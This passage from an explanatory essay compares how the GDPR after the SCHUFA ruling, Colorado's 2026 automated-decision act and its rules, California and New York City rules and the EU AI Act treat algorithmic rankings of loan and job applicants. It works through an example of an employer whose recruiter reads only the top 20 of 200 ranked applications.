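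The score therefore counts as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The finding about banks covers only refusals. A bad score could still determine that an applicant is refused, even though a good one might not guarantee a loan. Similarly, a place in the first 20 on the employer's list doesn't guarantee an interview, but everyone ranked lower misses out.

The court also worried about a gap in protection. If producing the score were only preparation, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind it, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing. The bank would have made the decision but couldn't explain the score, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates it. OQ would then have a right to an explanation but couldn't get it from either of them. Under the court's reading, the score is unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly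 consents. Even then, safeguards such as human intervention must accompany it.

In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, the lawyers Boardman and Lölfing argue for a narrow reading. They call the court's premise questionable because, in their experience, credit agencies typically tell lenders in their contracts to consider other factors too. They also suggest that the ruling may not extend to situations without a gap in protection. The first argument is weak if the finding about banks was right, because a contract term doesn't change what lenders do with a low score. The second could help an employer that runs its own model, since the employer holds both the ranking and the information about how it was produced. An employer that buys rankings from a vendor is in much the same position as OQ's bank.

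Later rulings have applied the test beyond lending. In December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court considered a system that the public employment service had built to sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work. Counsellors had the final say, but the court held that what mattered was how far the calculated figure determined their choice. In February 2025, the EU court ruled in the case of a woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone wasn't enough. Anyone who ranks people with a decision model could find such an explanation difficult to give, because the model returns probabilities without reasons.

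### Colorado's "material influence"

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. An output does this if it is more than a minimal factor in the decision and affects the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully changing how somebody decides. A model that can only rank options can still narrow the ones a person considers, so preventing it from proposing its own options doesn't take it outside the law.

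The shop's lamp refunds fall outside the Act because they involve none of the listed matters. A city housing office probably falls outside it too, since Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports the state's position that the Act doesn't apply to state and local governments. A private landlord who ranks tenants would have to comply.

The Act leaves open what "minimal" means. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions for comment. Under the first, a factor is minimal only if its effect on the outcome is trivial. Under the second, it can be minimal if other factors played a significantly larger role.

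The choice of definition matters when an employer gives a model's score 10% of the weight and interviews 90%. Suppose one finalist gets 80 from the interviewers and 90 from the model, and another gets 81 and 60. The totals are 81 and 78.9, so the model's score reverses the interviewers' order. The first definition would very likely cover the model's score, but the second might not, because the interviews counted for nine times as much.

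The department's October draft adopted the second definition and added a presumption in the other direction. An output about a person, such as a rank or score, is presumed to be a material influence if it is consistent with the outcome and either the decision-maker reviewed it or somebody used it to screen what she saw. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the output was only a minimal factor. Mondaq lists relevant evidence, such as whether the recruiter independently analysed substantial primary evidence, had the expertise and authority to disagree, or reached a different result. Internal instructions to treat the ranking as authoritative would count against the employer.

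### The dispute over the presumption

Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that the October draft confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software still triggers the presumption, so a more accurate tool triggers it more often. The arithmetic supports him. If a recruiter and a model each judge 90% of applicants correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82% of applicants without either influencing the other.

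The usual answer is that only the employer can produce the evidence. It knows what the recruiter saw, when she saw it and what else she read, and it could run the replacement test on past cases. The presumption also allows the employer to keep using the ranking, as long as it can show that its human review was real. The objection hardly applies to the 180 applicants whose applications went unread, because nobody formed an independent opinion of them that could happen to match the model's.

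SIFMA (2026), a financial industry trade association, raises the further objection that using automation to sort applications or accounts for human review shouldn't count as influencing the human decision. That is reasonable if the sorting only determines who gets extra attention and nobody is refused until a person has considered their case, but much less so if the software refuses everyone it doesn't pass on. The Act similarly excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or route information for human review, but a ranking that determines who gets an interview doesn't fit that exclusion well.

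Another industry group, CCIA (2026), complained that Colorado's threshold was much lower than California's. The department moved partway towards California's threshold, and National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026) describes the definition it chose as the one closer to California's. Consumer groups wanted stronger rules, and EPIC, a privacy organisation, argued for them in written comments and at the October hearing.

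The department adopted its final rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text as applying the presumption to a rank or score that the employer reviews "before or during the decision-making process". Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) lists three situations in which an output may count: the decision-maker reviews it, somebody uses it to filter or organise what she considers, or it makes the decision without meaningful human involvement. None of the three depends on whether the outcome matched the output, so by this list a recruiter who looks at a ranking and departs from it is also covered at first, though her departure would be good evidence for the employer.

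The hiring experiment shows a weakness in the evidence for rebutting the presumption. Wilson and colleagues' participants had all five résumés and were free to ignore the recommendations, yet their choices followed the recommendations' bias. A recruiter can likewise have the information, expertise and authority to disagree and still be swayed. One item in the August notice, a judgement the recruiter recorded before she could see the model's output, would be more convincing. Recording a judgement first closely matches the design that worked in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment.

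If the Act applies, the employer must notify applicants that it uses such a system and keep records for three years. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the employer must also describe the system's role in plain language. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gave the example of telling an unsuccessful candidate that an automated score had counted as much as the interviewers' scores. The October draft also required the employer to say whether the system had rejected the person automatically.

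A rejected applicant can ask for a human review where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. SIFMA wanted businesses to be able to deny these reviews for high-volume decisions, including rejected job applications. The adopted rules instead require a company that declines a review because of cost to support its refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

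Enforcement may start late. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 a business generally gets 60 days to correct a violation first. The AI company xAI is also challenging the Act in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the Act, and the attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

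### California, New York City and the EU AI Act

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the two states' thresholds as vastly different. California's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A person counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

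The test covers only procedure, so an employer whose recruiters meet all three requirements is outside the rules even if they follow the ranking every time. Colorado has no such general exception for human review, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out. California employers must also follow separate anti-discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, which cover software that merely "facilitates" a human employment decision.

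New York City's hiring-tool law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, falls between the two. It covers a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules limit that phrase to three cases: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. A score that counts for 30% beside two other criteria at 35% each is therefore exempt, no matter how often it changes the result.

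An employer that uses a covered tool needs an independent bias audit from the past year and must publish a summary. The audit compares groups by sex, race and ethnicity. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median and divides it by the share for the highest-scoring group. This can miss bias at the top of a list. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio is 1.0, which is perfect. But if the first 20 places go to 15 men and five women, women reach the recruiter at only a third of the men's rate:

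| Where the auditor draws the line | Women above it | Men above it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| First 20 places | 5 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.33 |

Few employers seem to have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. An employer may have no report because it uses no covered tool, or because it has decided that its tool isn't covered, and outsiders can't tell which. In December 2025, the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

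The EU AI Act classes software for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. It exempts systems that pose no significant risk, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify by performing only a "preparatory task", such as indexing or translating applications. Ranking the applicants generally wouldn't qualify, because the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and profiling includes using personal data to assess how well somebody is likely to perform at work. So an employer generally can't use this exemption by arguing that a ranking of people is only preparation, as SCHUFA argued about its scores under the GDPR. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing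 them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems.

### Two hundred applicants

The employer's ranking gives different results for the applications the recruiter reads and those she doesn't. The table assumes she analyses each of the 20 applications properly and has the authority to ignore the order. The entries follow from the wording of the rules, and a court or regulator might disagree.

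| Rule | The 20 applicants she reads | The 180 she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after SCHUFA | Probably not an automated decision, unless she draws strongly on the order | Very likely an automated decision |
| Colorado | Presumed to be a material influence, but the employer can rebut this | Very likely a material influence |
| California privacy rules | Outside the rules | Probably covered, because no person was involved |
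| New York City | Covered only if the rank outweighs every other criterion | Probably covered, because the rank was the only criterion |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk |

The employer might reply that the recruiter was free to read further down the list, so she decided about the other 180 by stopping. Formally, she did, but she knew nothing about them except their rank. If the list had been in random order instead of the model's, about 18 of the 20 people she read about would have been different.

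Barnes & Thornburg discuss a similar case, in which a manager mainly interviews the highest-ranked of several hundred applicants. They conclude that the ranking may have materially influenced the outcome even though a person made the final choice.

The employer could change the procedure. If the recruiter read all 200 applications in random order and recorded her verdicts before seeing the ranking, the employer would have strong evidence of independent judgement under every test based on influence, but it would lose the time it bought the model to save. A quicker measure is to have her also read 20 applications drawn at random from the other 180. This gives some low-ranked applicants a chance and can show that the model is missing good people, but it can't establish that the rest were rightly rejected. Even if she found nobody worth interviewing among those 20, as many as 23 suitable applicants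 could remain among the 180, at 95% confidence.
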